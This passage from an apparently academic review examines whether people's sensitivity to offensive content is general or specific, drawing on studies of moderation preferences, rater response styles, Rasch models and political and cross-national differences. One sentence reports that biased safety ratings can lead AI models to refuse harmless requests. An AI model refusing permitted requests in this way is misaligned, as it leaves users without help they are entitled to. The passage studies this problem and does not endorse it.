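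The researchers recruited a separate group of people for each target, so differences between the targets are less certain than differences between the kinds of post. In a second study, 3,734 people saw attacks on Democrats or Republicans. Incivility and intolerance each raised support for action by 21 to 22 points, and threats raised it by 52. The viewer's party made less difference, with Democrats about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want action.

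Someone who wants the platform to act on a threat against gay people might be happy for it to leave up a threat against a billionaire, so a single setting for "violent threats" would get one of those wrong. But people can still differ, whatever the size of the average effects. About half of those who saw the intolerant posts about gay people wanted the platform to do nothing. Everyone who saw these posts read much the same words about the same target, so the disagreement must have come mostly from the viewers. The effect of the target also depends on who the viewer is. Democrats were 45 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want action on these posts, but there was no clear gap for intolerant posts about the other two targets.

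Each participant judged only one post, so the experiments can't show whether people who want threats removed also want insults removed, or how either relates to strictness about sex or gore. They also measured support for restrictions rather than personal reactions.

### Intent, outcome and setting

The same words or pictures can also be more acceptable from one person than from another. Kim (2025), in *When Is Digital Censorship Permissible?*, ran seven studies of how people think platforms should decide what to censor. The first, which was exploratory, found that people care about a post's content (such as nudity, swearing or violence), the intent behind it (such as to hurt someone, make a joke or raise awareness) and its outcome (what could happen if it stays up).

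Platforms have mostly decided what to censor based on a post's content. In four studies, people found these decisions more acceptable when the platform also considered the poster's intent, even when leaving the post up would have bad consequences. For example, users may tolerate a graphic image if they think the poster was campaigning for a cause.

Kim argues that people think of social media as conversation. In conversation, we usually try to work out what someone meant before taking offence, and people expect platforms to do the same. If so, intent should matter less where a post seems less like conversation, and the last two studies found this. People put less weight on intent on professional platforms such as LinkedIn than on social ones such as Facebook, and less when a post was public than when only close friends could see it.

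These results are a problem for any filter that looks only at what a post contains. They are less of a problem for the idea that people have stable sensitivities, because Kim asked people what platforms should do, and their answers may differ from what they want to see themselves. Ben could agree that a charity should be free to post pictures of war wounds and still not want to see them. People may also differ in how much weight they give to intent, in which case a good profile would need to include that.

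### Sensitivities to a single thing

Some sensitivities don't fit the usual categories. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) reports on 12 people who found ordinary content distressing. After a miscarriage, one woman couldn't bear to see friends' pregnancy announcements. A man with an eating disorder wanted to see photographs of his friends at restaurants, but not the food. Another participant had a phobia of jewellery, especially piercings. Settings for violence, sex, hate or gore would not have helped any of them.

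Small details often changed how participants reacted. A participant with a phobia of centipedes reacted the same way to a picture of brain coral in her son's book, because the pattern looked similar. She found written mentions less threatening than pictures, and even useful as a warning. A veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder found text worse, because it left more to his imagination.

These sensitivities can also change, so a viewer's profile could become inaccurate within months. The woman with the centipede phobia said that what she was willing to risk seeing varied from day to day, so she kept leaving and rejoining online groups. The other woman avoided the internet altogether for months after her miscarriage.

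Rashed and Jahanbakhsh built a browser extension, DIY-MOD, for people like this. Users describe in their own words what they want to avoid, how much it bothers them, and how long the filter should last. The software changes only the distressing part of a post, for example by painting over a plate of food but leaving the people around it. Fifteen people tried it on Reddit for about an hour each, and many said it gave them more control. Some of their filters were for phobias and trauma, while others were for television spoilers or discussions of student loans.

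Twelve of them later compared ways of altering posts that had been chosen to match their sensitivities. Even the same person sometimes wanted different treatments for similar subjects. One woman wanted a random photograph of an injured animal completely covered. But she had been following a news story about the arrest of someone who had hurt a dog, which gave her a reason to look at its photograph, and she preferred to see that one redrawn in an impressionist style.

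The interviews show that such sensitivities exist but not how common they are, because Rashed and Jahanbakhsh sought out people whom ordinary moderation had failed, including in online groups about phobias and trauma. They cite estimates that eating disorders affect about 9 per cent of people and that 10 to 20 per cent of known pregnancies end in loss, so a large minority may have such a sensitivity at some point. Nobody in these studies rated a wide range of content, so we can't tell whether the woman who avoids pregnancy announcements is also stricter than average about violence or sex.

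The researchers also did not measure the same people's sensitivities repeatedly over weeks or months, so the evidence that sensitivities change comes from participants' own accounts. Broader attitudes, such as the belief that words can do lasting harm, seem steadier, at least over the two weeks that Pratt and colleagues tested. Someone's general sensitivity could stay stable for years even if, for a few months of that time, they were unable to look at a picture of a baby.

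## Whether the correlations show a trait or the way people answer

Someone who rates pornography, a stabbing and a racist joke 6 out of 7 for offensiveness may strongly dislike all three, or they may tend to give everything a 6. If strict answers correlate mainly because the questions share a format, the general factor is partly an artefact, and the case for separate sensitivities is stronger. If they still correlate when researchers ask in different ways, people probably have something like a general sensitivity.

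Zakharin and Bates couldn't tell whether their second general factor was an overall level of moral concern or just a habit of agreeing. Many of the questionnaires on harm and disgust have the same problem, because all their questions use the same scale and a high answer always means a stronger reaction.

### What a habit of answering can do

Some people use the high end of every scale, some prefer the two extremes, and others stay near the middle. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that these response styles can affect the ratings companies use to train AI models, and lead the models to refuse harmless requests.

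Even a weak habit of giving high ratings can have a big effect on a total score. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions each on violence, sex, hate and gore, and that the four sensitivities are unrelated. Each sensitivity accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in answers to its own ten questions. The habit accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in answers to every question, and the rest is noise.

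Two questions on different topics would then correlate at only .10. But the habit would account for 47 per cent of the variation in total scores, because it shifts all 40 of a person's answers in the same direction, while the noise and the four sensitivities partly cancel out. Omega hierarchical would therefore be .47, even though nobody in this population has a general sensitivity.

A tendency to choose the ends of the rating scale makes a person look strict about scenes that most people rate above the midpoint and lenient about scenes that most people rate below it. Ratings of severe scenes will therefore correlate with each other, whatever the scenes show, and researchers could mistake the resulting factor for a content category.

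Careless answering can look like leniency. In the *PluriHarms* ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who answered less consistently tended to rate the requests as less harmful on average (r = −.65). Someone who answers at random on a scale from 0 to 100 will average about 50. If attentive people average 70 on every topic, the careless person will seem lenient about all of them, and a mixture of careful and careless people will produce a general factor. But some of the −.65 correlation may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything 90 or more has little room to be inconsistent.

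### Asking about the same content in different ways

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate what people report from how they report it. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations in a table that Campbell and Fiske called a multitrait–multimethod matrix. Here the traits are reactions to different kinds of content, and the methods are different questions about those reactions.

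The first of two surveys in Zhang's (2023) *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* can serve this purpose, although Zhang designed it for another. In it, 544 students at the University of Hawai'i rated from 1 to 7 how much pornography, portrayals of heavy drinking and media violence offended them. They then rated how much each would offend other Americans and how much they would support censoring it. The table gives the correlations between the students' own offence and their support for censorship.

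| | Offence: pornography | Offence: drinking | Offence: violence | Ban: pornography | Ban: drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence: drinking | .65 | | | | |
| Offence: violence | .58 | .56 | | | |
| Ban: pornography | **.55** | .33 | .36 | | |
| Ban: drinking | .44 | **.46** | .38 | .71 | |
| Ban: violence | .38 | .32 | **.42** | .68 | .77 |

The figures in bold are correlations between answers to different questions about the same content. For example, students who found pornography more offensive tended to be more in favour of banning it (.55). The six plain figures around them are correlations between answers to different questions about different content, such as offence at pornography and support for banning violence (.38). The figures in the top and bottom-right corners are correlations between answers to the same question about different content.

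Zhang doesn't report averages, but they are easy to work out from the table:

| What the two answers share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The ban question, but not the content | .72 |
| The offence question, but not the content | .60 |
| The content, but not the question | .48 |
| Neither | .37 |

In the second table, answers to the same question about different subjects correlate more strongly than answers to different questions about the same subject. For example, a student's view on banning pornography predicts their view on banning violence better than how much violence offended them does. If the answers mainly reflected separate sensitivities to each kind of content, .48 would be the highest figure in the table.

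Students' offense at one kind of content correlates only slightly more with wanting to ban that kind (.48) than with wanting to ban another kind (.37). If answers follow a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 students who are more offended than average by one kind of content are also keener than average to ban it, and about 62 are keener than average to ban a given one of the other two kinds.

We can turn these averages into a rough breakdown of the variation in each answer. Suppose that an answer is the sum of something that affects all of a person's answers, something tied to the content, something tied to the question, and everything else. Then the shares are:

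| | Offence | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all answers | 37% | 37% |
| Tied to the content | 11% | 11% |
| Tied to the question | 23% | 35% |
| Everything else | 29% | 17% |

The 11 per cent tied to content is an average, and pornography accounts for most of it. Offence at pornography correlates with support for banning it at .55, compared with an average of .38 when only one of the two answers is about pornography, a gap of .17. The gap is .09 for heavy drinking and .06 for violence, and both could easily be chance in a sample of this size. So sex looks like the most distinct category, as it did in the Florida survey by Fisher, Cook and Shirkey.

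The part tied to the question can reflect a real opinion, not just a habit of answering. Someone who opposes censorship on principle will reject all three bans, even if all three kinds of content upset them. Their answers reflect a view about censorship, not a sensitivity to content. Surveys that ask only about bans, such as those using Lambe's Willingness to Censor scale, will therefore tend to find a general factor that partly reflects people's views on free speech.

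The 37 per cent shared by all answers is the best candidate for a general sensitivity, but it could also contain a response style, such as a habit of giving high ratings, because every question used a scale from 1 to 7. That habit should also raise the students' guesses about other Americans, and so make those guesses correlate with everything else. But their correlations with support for banning a different kind of content average only .25. A habit that affects all answers equally can't explain more than that, unless something else is lowering those correlations. It could account for up to two thirds of the 37 per cent, but probably not all of it.

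These figures come from one question for each combination of content and reaction, so "everything else" mixes slips and misreadings with real reactions, such as being offended by pornography without wanting to ban it. The survey also grouped all the questions about the students' own offence, which may have made those answers more alike. The students' average age was 20, and more than half were Asian American. Zhang didn't ask about hate or gore, and heavy drinking isn't a typical example of harmful content. The part tied to content might be larger in a survey that compared racist speech with surgery.

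### Offence to oneself and harm to others

People usually think that disreputable media content affects others more than it affects them. The more harm they think it does to others, the more they tend to support restricting it. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect. A common explanation for the support for restrictions is that people want to protect others.

Zhang tested whether offence works the same way. In the second survey, 727 American adults recruited online, with a median age of 39, rated how much pornography, beer commercials and graphic violence offended them and most other Americans. They also judged the harm of each by rating how likely it was to make people promiscuous, prone to binge drinking or violent, respectively. They thought the content was more likely to change others than themselves, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale in each case.

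The next table shows how well each rating predicted support for a ban when Zhang held sex, age, race and the other three ratings constant. A coefficient of .67 means that people who were one point more offended scored .67 points higher on support for the ban.

| | Pornography | Beer commercials | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offends me | .67 | .51 | .55 |
| Offends others | −.04 | .07 | .02 |
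| Harms me | .09 | .03 | .03 |
| Harms others | .11 | .21 | .30 |

Zhang found the usual third-person effect for harm. People supported bans more if they thought the content harmed others, while perceived harm to themselves made no significant difference. For offence, only people's own offence predicted whether they wanted a ban, even though they thought others were more offended than they were themselves.

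A response style is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link between offence and bans. Someone who gives high ratings to everything would also give high ratings on the other three questions, and the analysis holds those constant. Four single ratings can't remove a response style completely, but what remains would be unlikely to produce a coefficient of .51 or more.

The results also show why support for a ban is a poor measure of sensitivity. One person may want to ban violent films because the films upset them. Another may enjoy violent films but worry that they make teenagers aggressive. Both could give the ban a 6, although only the first would want a filter for their own viewing.

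Zhang suggests that offence draws on the moral concern with purity and judged harm on the concern with care. If so, offence should matter most for pornography and harm most for violence. Harm to others did matter more for violence (.30) than for pornography (.11), but people's own offence was still the stronger predictor for violence, which Zhang admits is awkward for this explanation. Supporters of dyadic morality can also object that the harm questions covered only changes in viewers' behaviour. Someone who thinks pornography exploits its performers could rate it as harmless on these questions and still want to ban it because of the harm it does.

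In this older sample, offence at a kind of content correlated with support for banning it at .64 to .73, compared with .42 to .55 among the students. Adults may have more settled opinions, or people who answer surveys for pay may try harder to be consistent. Zhang doesn't report how answers about one kind of content correlated with answers about another in this sample, so we can't tell whether the part of the correlation specific to each kind of content was also larger. Anyone could check this using the raw data, which are public.

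### Strict raters and severe comments

Another problem arises when different people rate different material, since a comment may get a high rating because it is hateful or because a strict person read it. The Measuring Hate Speech project at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to separate these two causes. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11,143 Americans rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

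Raters answered ten questions about each comment, on things like whether it was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising, or called for violence or genocide. The researchers then used a many-facet Rasch model, a method that psychologists developed for tests marked by several examiners. For any two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model predicts the odds that a rater picks the more severe one:

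log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − difficulty of the step − reluctance of the rater

The question's difficulty accounts for far more comments being insulting than genocidal. The step's difficulty accounts for some answers being rarer than others. The rater's reluctance is how hateful a comment has to be before that person calls it hateful. Kennedy and colleagues call this reluctance "severity", which is confusing because a rater with high severity has low sensitivity.

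Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 2, the question has a difficulty of 1 and the step has a difficulty of 0. A rater with a reluctance of 0 has log odds of 2 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, or a 73 per cent chance of picking the more severe answer. A rater with a reluctance of 1 has a 50 per cent chance. A milder comment, with a hatefulness of 1, also has a 73 per cent chance of getting the more severe answer if its rater has a reluctance of −1. Nobody could therefore tell from one answer whether the comment was more hateful or the rater was stricter.

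The researchers could separate a rater's strictness from the hatefulness of the comments because different people rated some of the same comments. Each person rated 26 comments, including six from a set of 70 chosen to cover the whole range from supportive to genocidal. Hundreds of people rated each of those 70. If someone rates their six higher than most people do, the model treats that person as strict and adjusts for it when estimating how hateful the other comments they rated are.

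People differed consistently in how strict they were. The reliability of the reluctance estimates was 94 per cent, so only about 6 per cent of the variation in them came from estimation error. Kennedy and colleagues point out that a strict rater and a lenient one should disagree about the same comment. Researchers should therefore look at whether each rater is consistent, rather than take low agreement between raters as a sign of bad data, as they often do.

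High reliability doesn't show that the differences are a trait, though. The model separates a rater's strictness from a comment's hatefulness, but it would give the same reluctance score to a strict rater and to one who just likes high ratings. Each person also gave all their answers in one sitting (median 49 minutes), so a bad mood could have affected every answer.

The data cleaning may also have made strictness look more uniform than it is. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) report in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that they removed raters whose answers were much more or much less erratic than the model predicted, raters with extreme levels of reluctance, and raters who had rushed or failed other checks. That left 8,472 raters. Many of those removed were probably careless, but the model gives each person a single level of strictness, so the answers of someone who is very strict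 about slurs and relaxed about threats would also look erratic.

Mishra and colleagues object to this family of models on similar grounds. If people really see severity differently, a model that puts everyone on one scale will treat their differences as error. In their analysis, they measured separately whether each step up the scale meant a worse image and whether a group could tell unsafe images from safe ones. Latinx and East Asian raters did worse than others on the first measure, judged against the guidelines of trained raters, but about as well on the second. The difference between a 2 and a 3 may therefore mean less from one group than from another, even if both groups broadly agree about what is unsafe.

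A rater's strictness can also depend on whom a comment attacks. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) estimated raters' reluctance to choose severe answers separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. For a typical Black rater, the odds of choosing a more severe answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For a typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97. A general tendency to give high ratings can't explain that difference, because it would affect both sets of comments equally. But the ratio varied widely among both Black and white raters, and most people showed no statistically significant difference between the two sets. Each person had rated only a handful of these comments, so much of the variation was probably noise.

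A version of this problem also affects AI models that rate comments. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the Berkeley questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine were more likely than the median human to report signs of hate. They were especially likely to label a comment hate speech, but most were less likely than expected to rate it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide.

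Then the researchers reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first. Four of the nine models gave significantly less severe answers about the same comments. For the model most affected, the odds of picking the less severe of two neighbouring answers rose by a factor of 1.84. Apparent strictness can therefore depend on the format of a questionnaire, at least in language models, and the same test would be worth running on people.

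### Harm to me and harm to other people

Asking people to rate harm both to themselves and to others can also show whether a group is more sensitive or just gives higher ratings. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, many of them violent, sexual or stereotyped. The 637 raters each saw about 50 images, along with the prompts that produced them, and rated from 0 to 4 how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it.

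| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | .98 | 1.21 | .22 |
| Men | .77 | 1.13 | .36 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | .14 |
| White | .70 | 1.04 | .34 |

Every group rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, which is the third-person effect again. But the groups' ratings differed much more for harm to self than for harm to others. Women's ratings were .21 higher than men's for harm to self and .08 higher for harm to others. Black raters' ratings were .39 higher than white raters' for harm to self and .19 higher for harm to others.

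If women simply used higher numbers, both of their ratings should have been higher than men's by about the same amount. On that reasoning, a response style explains at most .08 of the .21. The argument isn't conclusive, because women and men may also differ in how sensitive they think other people are. The question didn't say who the "others" were, so one rater may have been thinking of children and another of their friends.

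Wang and colleagues also tested whether the difference between women and men came from images of women. When they removed 350 images that were sexual or related to gender, the difference between women's gap and men's hardly changed (−.155 before and −.140 after). It should have shrunk more if it came mainly from a sensitivity to sexual images, so this is modest evidence for something more general. In research on disgust, by contrast, women and men differ much more in their disgust at sex than at pathogens.

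Black raters were on average the strictest group, but the pattern reversed for one image. Its prompt used a racial slur for Black people, and all the Black raters who saw the image labelled it safe, while all the other raters labelled it unsafe. People who just gave high harm ratings to everything wouldn't make an exception like that.

These are averages for large groups, so they are weak evidence about individuals. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which compares ratings of AI-generated images on the same scale, the probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was only .55. The wording was also vague. According to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduces a dataset of such ratings, raters had to say how "harmful or offensive" they found each image, so a rater who thought an image was offensive but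 harmless couldn't say so. None of these papers reports how one person's ratings of sexual images correlate with their ratings of violent ones, so they can't show directly how general anyone's sensitivity is.

### Telling strict people from people who give high ratings

Supporters of a general sensitivity can reply that someone who gives strict ratings on every scale may really be strict. The correlations can't rule this out, because a trait and an answering habit that raise every answer equally produce the same correlations. Statistical corrections don't solve this problem. A common one subtracts each person's average from all their answers. This would correctly show that Ana and Ben have opposite profiles, but it would also make someone who rates everything 9 look identical to someone who rates everything 2, even if the first person really is upset by everything.

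Asking people again later doesn't settle the question either. Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time as one sign of a genuine preference, but a habit of answering can also be stable. The stable scores that Pratt and colleagues found might partly reflect a lasting tendency to choose one end of the slider. Two other signs on the list are more useful here: that the preference survives a change of wording, and that it predicts what people do.

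The easiest check is to include questions that have nothing to do with harm. McGrath and Haslam asked people whether yeast is an animal and chess is a sport, and found that the answers were only weakly related to how broad people's concepts of harm were. A content survey could ask people to rate the brightness of a picture or the speed of a car on the same scale they use for harm. If people who rated content as more harmful also gave higher ratings for brightness, we should suspect a response style.

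Forced-choice questions prevent people from giving everything a high rating. People say whether they would rather avoid a sex scene or a surgery scene, instead of rating each one separately. Ana would choose the sex scene and Ben the surgery. But this format also hides differences in general sensitivity, since someone who hates both scenes and someone who barely minds either must still pick one. Forced choices are therefore good for testing whether specific sensitivities exist, but they can't show whether a general one does.

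Researchers could get around this by offering the same alternative to every scene. People could choose between watching a scene for 30 seconds and looking at a blank screen for one, two or five minutes. Someone with a high general sensitivity should accept longer waits to avoid gore, sex and racist abuse. Some people are more patient than others, so researchers would also need to measure how long each person would wait to avoid something merely boring.

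Ordinary viewing choices are more realistic. Scrivner's research on morbid curiosity shows that a questionnaire can predict these choices well. But people also skip scenes for reasons other than sensitivity, such as boredom or having their parents in the room, so measuring sensitivity reliably this way would take many choices from each person.

Physiological measures, such as sweating, heart rate and facial muscle movement, don't use a rating scale. If people who say that everything upsets them also react more strongly to gore, sex and abuse on these measures, a habit of giving high ratings can't fully explain the correlations. Some people's bodies react more to everything, so researchers would have to adjust for this, perhaps by measuring each person's response to a sudden loud noise. Sweating increases with both sexual arousal and distress, so on its own it could make someone who enjoys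 a sex scene look like someone who can't bear it. None of these measures would help with judged harm or support for a ban, since a person can calmly believe that a film is dangerous.

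## Whether the pattern holds across political groups and countries

Even if sensitivity to harmful content is a real trait, its structure may differ between countries and political groups. Strictness about sex, violence and hate could be correlated in one country but not in another. Strictness about hate is the most likely to vary separately from the other two, because hate speech attacks groups that people may belong to, vote with or dislike. Right-wing authoritarians, for example, are stricter than other Americans about pornography but more lenient about hate speech.

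If people have one general sensitivity, groups can differ in how strict they are, but the strict members of every group should be strict about everything. If sensitivities are separate, a group can easily be stricter than another group about sex and more lenient about hate. If reactions depend more on the content than on the viewer, people everywhere should find roughly the same things worst.

### What has to match before groups can be compared

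Suppose a survey measures sensitivity to hate with questions about a racial slur, a sexist joke and a cartoon mocking a prophet, and researchers give it to religious and secular people. To compare the two groups, they add a starting point, called the intercept, to the formula for an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × sensitivity to hate + remainder

A question's intercept is the expected answer from someone of average sensitivity. Suppose the intercept for the cartoon question is 3 out of 7 among secular people and 5 among religious people, and everything else is the same. A religious person and a secular person who are equally sensitive to hate will then give different answers about the cartoon. Averaging the three questions would make religious people look two thirds of a point stricter about hate, although they are stricter only about the cartoon.

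Measurement invariance rules out problems like this. It has four levels, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which factor | The general layout of the factors |
| Weak | The loadings | How closely the factors are related |
| Strong | The intercepts | Average sensitivity |
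| Strict | The amount of variation in the remainders | Raw scores, which are equally noisy in both groups |

If religious people's answers about the cartoon correlated with their answers about nudity instead of those about the slur, even configural invariance would fail. The survey would then have no common dimension on which to compare the groups.

Two groups can therefore differ in how strict they are, or in which content they find worst, while their sensitivity has the same structure. Everyone in a country could think nudity is worse than violence, for example, and still differ from one another only in how strict they are about both. Most research on political groups and countries compares average strictness or how people rank content, and very little of it measures structure.

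### A questionnaire about hateful posts

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) tested all four levels on a questionnaire about hate speech. The researchers collected 98 definitions, interviewed seven researchers and worked with ten experts to write 39 statements, such as "This post encourages violence". They had 170 people use the statements to judge a hateful post and a neutral one. Thirteen of the statements fitted a model with five factors, including how violent the post was, how much its writer seemed to fear a group of people, and how groundless its accusations were. These factors describe aspects of judging a post rather than sensitivities to different kinds of content.

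Only about 27 of the participants were older than 33. Loadings and intercepts were much the same for older and younger people, and the model failed only at the strict level, because the unexplained variance in answers about violence and groundless accusations differed between the two age groups. Sang and Stanton conclude that older people have different beliefs about such content, but the failure shows only that answers to these questions were noisier in one group than in the other. With so few older people, the test could also have missed a real difference in loadings.

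The researchers also split the participants into high and low scorers on each of five personality traits, and the model failed at the strict level for these groups too. For conscientiousness, the questions about violence also failed at the strong level. More and less conscientious people who thought a post equally violent seemed to answer at least one question differently. This result was only just significant (p = .047), and with five traits and five factors, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

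### Whose side the content offends

Sang and Stanton didn't compare political groups, which is where researchers disagree most about whether strictness is consistent. In 1994, Suedfeld, Steel and Schmidt argued that support for censorship depends on both the work and the politics of the person judging it. On this view, someone who wants to ban attacks on their own side may be happy to allow attacks on the other, so their strictness about one would be weak evidence that they are strict in general.

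*Political ideologies and support for censorship* challenged this, finding that support for censorship was somewhat consistent across works with different politics. In both of its studies, one of 381 students and the other a statewide survey of 295 adults, conservatives generally supported censorship more, whatever the work contained. The researchers also thought a single left–right scale was too crude and proposed replacing it with two largely independent dimensions of political belief.

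In more recent American studies of hate speech, the left is stricter. In *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 3,357 adults imagined running a social media platform and decided what to do about posts attacking Black, white, Jewish or Palestinian people. In most conditions, Democrats were about 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove the posts. This was true even when the posts attacked white people or came from a Democrat.

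Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on which posts were worse. Both were more willing to act against attacks on Black and Jewish people than on white people, and stricter about more severe language. The exception was that only Democrats gave Palestinians more protection than they gave white people. People expected much more disagreement. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on white people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would.

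All four targets in that experiment were racial or ethnic groups, so it couldn't test whether people protect their own political side. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) included attacks on the left and the right, as well as on women and Muslim immigrants. They showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented posts each. Severity mattered most. On a hatefulness scale from 0 to 100, posts saying that members of a group should be killed scored 42 points higher than posts calling for milder forms of discrimination.

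Left-wing participants gave ratings about 6 points higher than right-wing participants on average. They saw more hate in attacks on women, Muslim immigrants and the left, but not in attacks on the right. People also tended to rate attacks on their own side as more hateful, although this was clear only in the United States. Suedfeld, Steel and Schmidt therefore seem to have been partly right, but the severity of a post matters much more than whose side it offends.

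Munzert and colleagues also report one result about structure, the correlation between ratings of how offensive and how hateful a post was, which was .89 among Americans and .79 among Germans. Perhaps Germans distinguish more between being offended by something and thinking it hateful. Both correlations would be high in any country because the posts ranged so widely, from "Women are just different from men" to calls for murder.

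Attitudes to hate have also followed a separate trend over time. Why Evolution Is True's *Free speech survey* (2018), a blog post, discusses an analysis of American surveys in which tolerance of most controversial speakers rose while tolerance of racist speakers stayed fairly flat, among both liberals and conservatives. Within each year, people who were less tolerant of rac
ist speakers may still have been less tolerant of the others too. But a total tolerance score would be a poor way to compare decades, because the same score could reflect different attitudes to racism.

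### When the same judgement leads to different answers

Members of different parties can also see a post the same way and still disagree about removing it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed Americans false headlines that favored either their own party or the other. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to consider removal censorship. The study also found some evidence that Democrats were more willing to leave up false headlines that helped their own party.

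This is an example of a difference in intercepts. If researchers used support for removal to measure how bad people think content is, Republicans would look less concerned than they are. The 10 to 20 point gap that Solomon and colleagues found may therefore reflect views about free speech as much as sensitivity to hate.

Different political groups can also follow the same rule but apply it to different content. Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray found in *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false* that people censor material that seems harmful and untrue to them, which often comes from their political opponents. This fits the theory of dyadic morality.

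### Broad concepts on the left and the right

McGrath and Haslam found that liberals scored higher on the Harm Concept Breadth Scale, but the scale covers topics such as prejudice and trauma, which tend to concern the left more. Harper, Purser and Baguley, in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?*, added topics that tend to concern the right. They asked 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021 to rate from 0 to 100 how well examples fitted six categories. Three categories were meant to reflect liberal concerns (prejudice, bullying and trauma) and three to reflect conservative concerns (sexual deviance, terrorism, and people's responsibility for their own misfortunes).

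The table gives some of the median ratings from the American sample.

| Category and type of example | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice: racism | 90.6 | 64.8 |
| Prejudice: homophobia | 74.0 | 32.4 |
| Bullying: physical aggression | 87.0 | 80.0 |
| Terrorism: activism | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Terrorism: political violence | 99.0 | 98.4 |
| Sexual deviance: illegal acts | 91.0 | 89.0 |
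| Sexual deviance: non-heterosexuality | 0.0 | 58.6 |

Liberals and conservatives each had broader concepts for most of the topics chosen to match their politics. With each point towards conservatism on a six-point scale, ratings in the liberal categories fell by about 5 points in Britain and 9 in the United States, while ratings in the conservative categories rose by about 4 and 10 points respectively. These effects cancelled out across all six categories, so political views made almost no difference to a person's overall average.

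There were exceptions. Liberals were slightly more willing to call political violence terrorism, and less willing to count everyday misfortunes, such as smashing a phone screen, as trauma. The two sides also nearly agreed about the most serious examples, such as shooting a politician.

Whether sensitivity is one dimension depends more on whether people with broad concepts on the left's topics also have broad concepts on the right's. Harper and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two, but we can estimate it from how much people's average ratings vary on each set of topics and on both sets combined. With political views held constant, it was roughly .76 in Britain and .35 in the United States. At those correlations, about 77 of every 100 British people with broader than average concepts on one set would also have broader than average concepts on the other, compared with 61 of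 every 100 Americans. If political views weren't held constant, the American correlation would be much lower, perhaps close to zero.

So a general tendency to apply these concepts broadly may be strong in one population and weak in another. But the British and American samples came from different survey companies more than four years apart, and the American one included few moderates. Participants also rated all 120 examples on the same slider, so a habit of giving high ratings could explain part of both correlations, and that habit may have been more common in the British panel.

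The choice of topics also exaggerates the political split. Calling sex between two men deviant reflects disapproval of gay people more than a broad concept of harm, and thinking that overweight people are responsible for their weight has little to do with harm. A survey about stabbings, surgery scenes and pornography would probably divide the parties less.

### Sex and violence on American television

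A 2005 survey shows that groups differ both in how strict they are and in what they find worst. Pew Research Center interviewed 1,505 Americans that March. *Support for Tougher Indecency Measures, But Worries About Government Intrusiveness* (2005) reports that 43 per cent were bothered more by violence on television and 33 per cent more by sex, while 17 per cent volunteered that the two bothered them equally. Democrats, Catholics, mainline Protestants, black Protestants and secular people were more concerned about violence. Republicans were fairly evenly split, and white evangelicals were much more concerned about sex.

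The difference between women and men followed a different pattern, with women about twice as likely as men to object strongly to each type of content. Sexual content bothered 39 per cent of women "a lot", compared with 20 per cent of men. The figures were 38 and 19 per cent for violence, and 41 and 22 per cent for adult language. We would expect this if women simply had a higher general sensitivity, although the gaps between women and men in research on disgust are much less even.

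A single control with adjustable levels could therefore have served women and men fairly well in 2005, but it would have served evangelicals and secular viewers badly. The survey predates streaming and smartphones, so it is better evidence that religious groups can disagree about which content is worst than of what each group would rank worst today.

### How countries rank harmful content

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, from clickbait to child exploitation. Each person judged a random half of these, naming a fine for the poster and an amount Facebook should spend on removing the content immediately. The researchers then rescaled each person's figures to the same range, which removed much of the difference between people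 who named large sums for everything and people who named small ones.

What remained was mainly the order in which people ranked the content, and countries agreed on this fairly well. The correlation between two countries' rankings ranged from .63 for Egypt and Vietnam to .89 for India and the Philippines. Agreement was strongest about the most and least severe kinds of content and weakest about those in between, which included most of the sexual and violent content. The table gives the median rank of the content in each category, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

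| Country | Violence | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23 | 32 |
| Brazil | 27 | 39.5 |
| Vietnam | 40 | 43.5 |
| Turkey | 41 | 37.5 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 37.5 |
| India | 43 | 30.5 |
| Egypt | 43 | 21.5 |
| Philippines | 46 | 32 |

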